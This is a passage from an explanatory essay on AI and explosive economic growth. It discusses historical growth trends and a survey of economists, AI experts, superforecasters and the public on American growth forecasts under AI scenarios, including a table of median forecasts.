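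Garfinkel's criticism barely affects this use of history. Nobody disputes that growth is far faster now than it was in 1500, and a single rise is enough to show that a long period of roughly stable growth can end. But that rise, from 0.3% to 3%, took about five centuries, so history has no example of a tenfold increase in growth within a few decades. It also can't show that AI would cause another increase.

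For people worried about AI, it may not matter whether an acceleration would continue an old trend or break with it. One commenter on Garfinkel's post wrote that if AI caused growth to accelerate again, he would be about equally worried about the risks either way.

Recent modelling relies less on the historical record. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the equations behind hyperbolic models of population and productivity to describe AI that improves itself. The rate of improvement typically depends on the current level of technology raised to some power, much as in Kremer's model. Whether this process explodes depends on numbers that researchers have to measure in AI development.

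### What economists and forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed five groups about the American economy for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the experts invited completed it, and two of the economists were from the group the researchers classed as well-known.

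Respondents forecast average annual growth in American output for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. They first gave an overall forecast, then one for each of three scenarios describing what AI could do by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI does most mental and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them today. Robots in this scenario can help in any home or factory. Respondents read that the scenarios described AI's abilities, and that laws, customs or practical difficulties might delay their use.

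On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and superforecasters 12.6%. The table shows the median growth forecasts, with AI company staff and policy researchers combined as "AI experts". The last column gives the range from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th percentile.

| Group | Overall, 2045–2049 | Rapid scenario, 2025–2029 | Rapid scenario, 2045–2049 | Range for rapid scenario, 2045–2049 |
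|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The overall forecasts are close to recent American growth of 2.4%, though the economists are more optimistic than most official forecasters. Even in the rapid scenario, they expect slower growth than the American average of about 4% between 1951 and 1973. Karger and colleagues note that no group forecasts growth near the 30% in Davidson's report.

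This is strong evidence that most of these people don't expect explosive growth, but much weaker evidence about how likely they think it is. Someone who gave 30% growth a 5% chance could still answer 3.5% for the median and 7% for the 90th percentile. Karger and colleagues also cut off their combined probability distributions at 10% growth so that a few extreme answers would not dominate, although some AI experts forecast growth well above that.

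Davidson had found the same problem in an earlier survey about growth to 2100. Every expert in it thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average. The survey did not cover outcomes they considered less than 10% likely. A long-run average can also be low despite explosive growth near the end of the period. If growth is 2% a year from 2020 to 2095 and 30% a year for the last five years of the century, the average is only about 3.6%.

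Economists' models of AI differ far more than the survey medians do. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. They also cite Anton Korinek's model of an economy with human-level AI, in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) bases one of its scenarios for world output on a Goldman Sachs estimate that widespread use of AI could raise output by 7% over ten years, or about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

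Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whom the survey paper also cites, put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. AI comes close to that in the survey's rapid scenario, yet the median economist expects 3.5% growth in that scenario.

### How far back the respondents look

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, groups by theme the reasons economists gave for their growth forecasts. Some economists appealed to history. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain growth of 10% or more, because none ever has. Others pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably. None of the themes in the summary concerns growth before industrialization, though individual respondents may have mentioned it.

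The economists therefore treat the industrial era as the relevant past, while Karnofsky and Christiano also include the change that began it. On Garfinkel's preferred account, the economists' choice is reasonable for ordinary forecasts, because growth before 1700 followed different rules. It is harder to defend when asking whether the rules could change again. No developed economy has grown by 10% a year for long, but before the 19th century no economy had sustained the 2% that rich countries later considered normal.

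The delays with earlier technologies explain economists' short-term forecasts better than their long-term ones. If AI could do most work by 2030, slow adoption would be a good reason to expect little extra growth before then. By 2045–2049, firms would have had at least fifteen years to adopt it, but the economists' median growth forecast for the rapid scenario rises only from 3.3% to 3.5%. The economists also mentioned limits that could last longer, including shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations, trade wars and large numbers of people leaving work.

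Respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs. Some questioned whether American output would still be a useful measure after such breakthroughs, and asked whether it would include economic activity in space.

### A dispute about AI or about economics

Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who expect very different growth mostly disagree about how capable AI will become, not about the economics. Karger and colleagues concluded the opposite after measuring how much of the variation in growth forecasts came from differences between scenarios and how much remained within them.

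Among economists and AI experts combined, differences between the rapid scenario and the other two account for only about 5% of the variation in growth forecasts for 2045–2049. Disagreement between people about growth in the same scenario accounts for another 26%, and each person's own uncertainty about it accounts for 69%. Most of the uncertainty would therefore remain even if forecasters knew what AI could do in 2030.

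The method probably understates how much AI's abilities matter. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, and someone who expects slow progress until then may still expect very capable AI by 2045. Capping growth at 10% also removes some of the most extreme outcomes, which respondents mostly expected under rapid progress. Even so, Cunningham's explanation can't account for the whole disagreement. When both groups were asked to assume the same AI abilities in 2030, the median AI expert still forecast growth in the late 2040s 1.8 percentage points higher than the median economist did.
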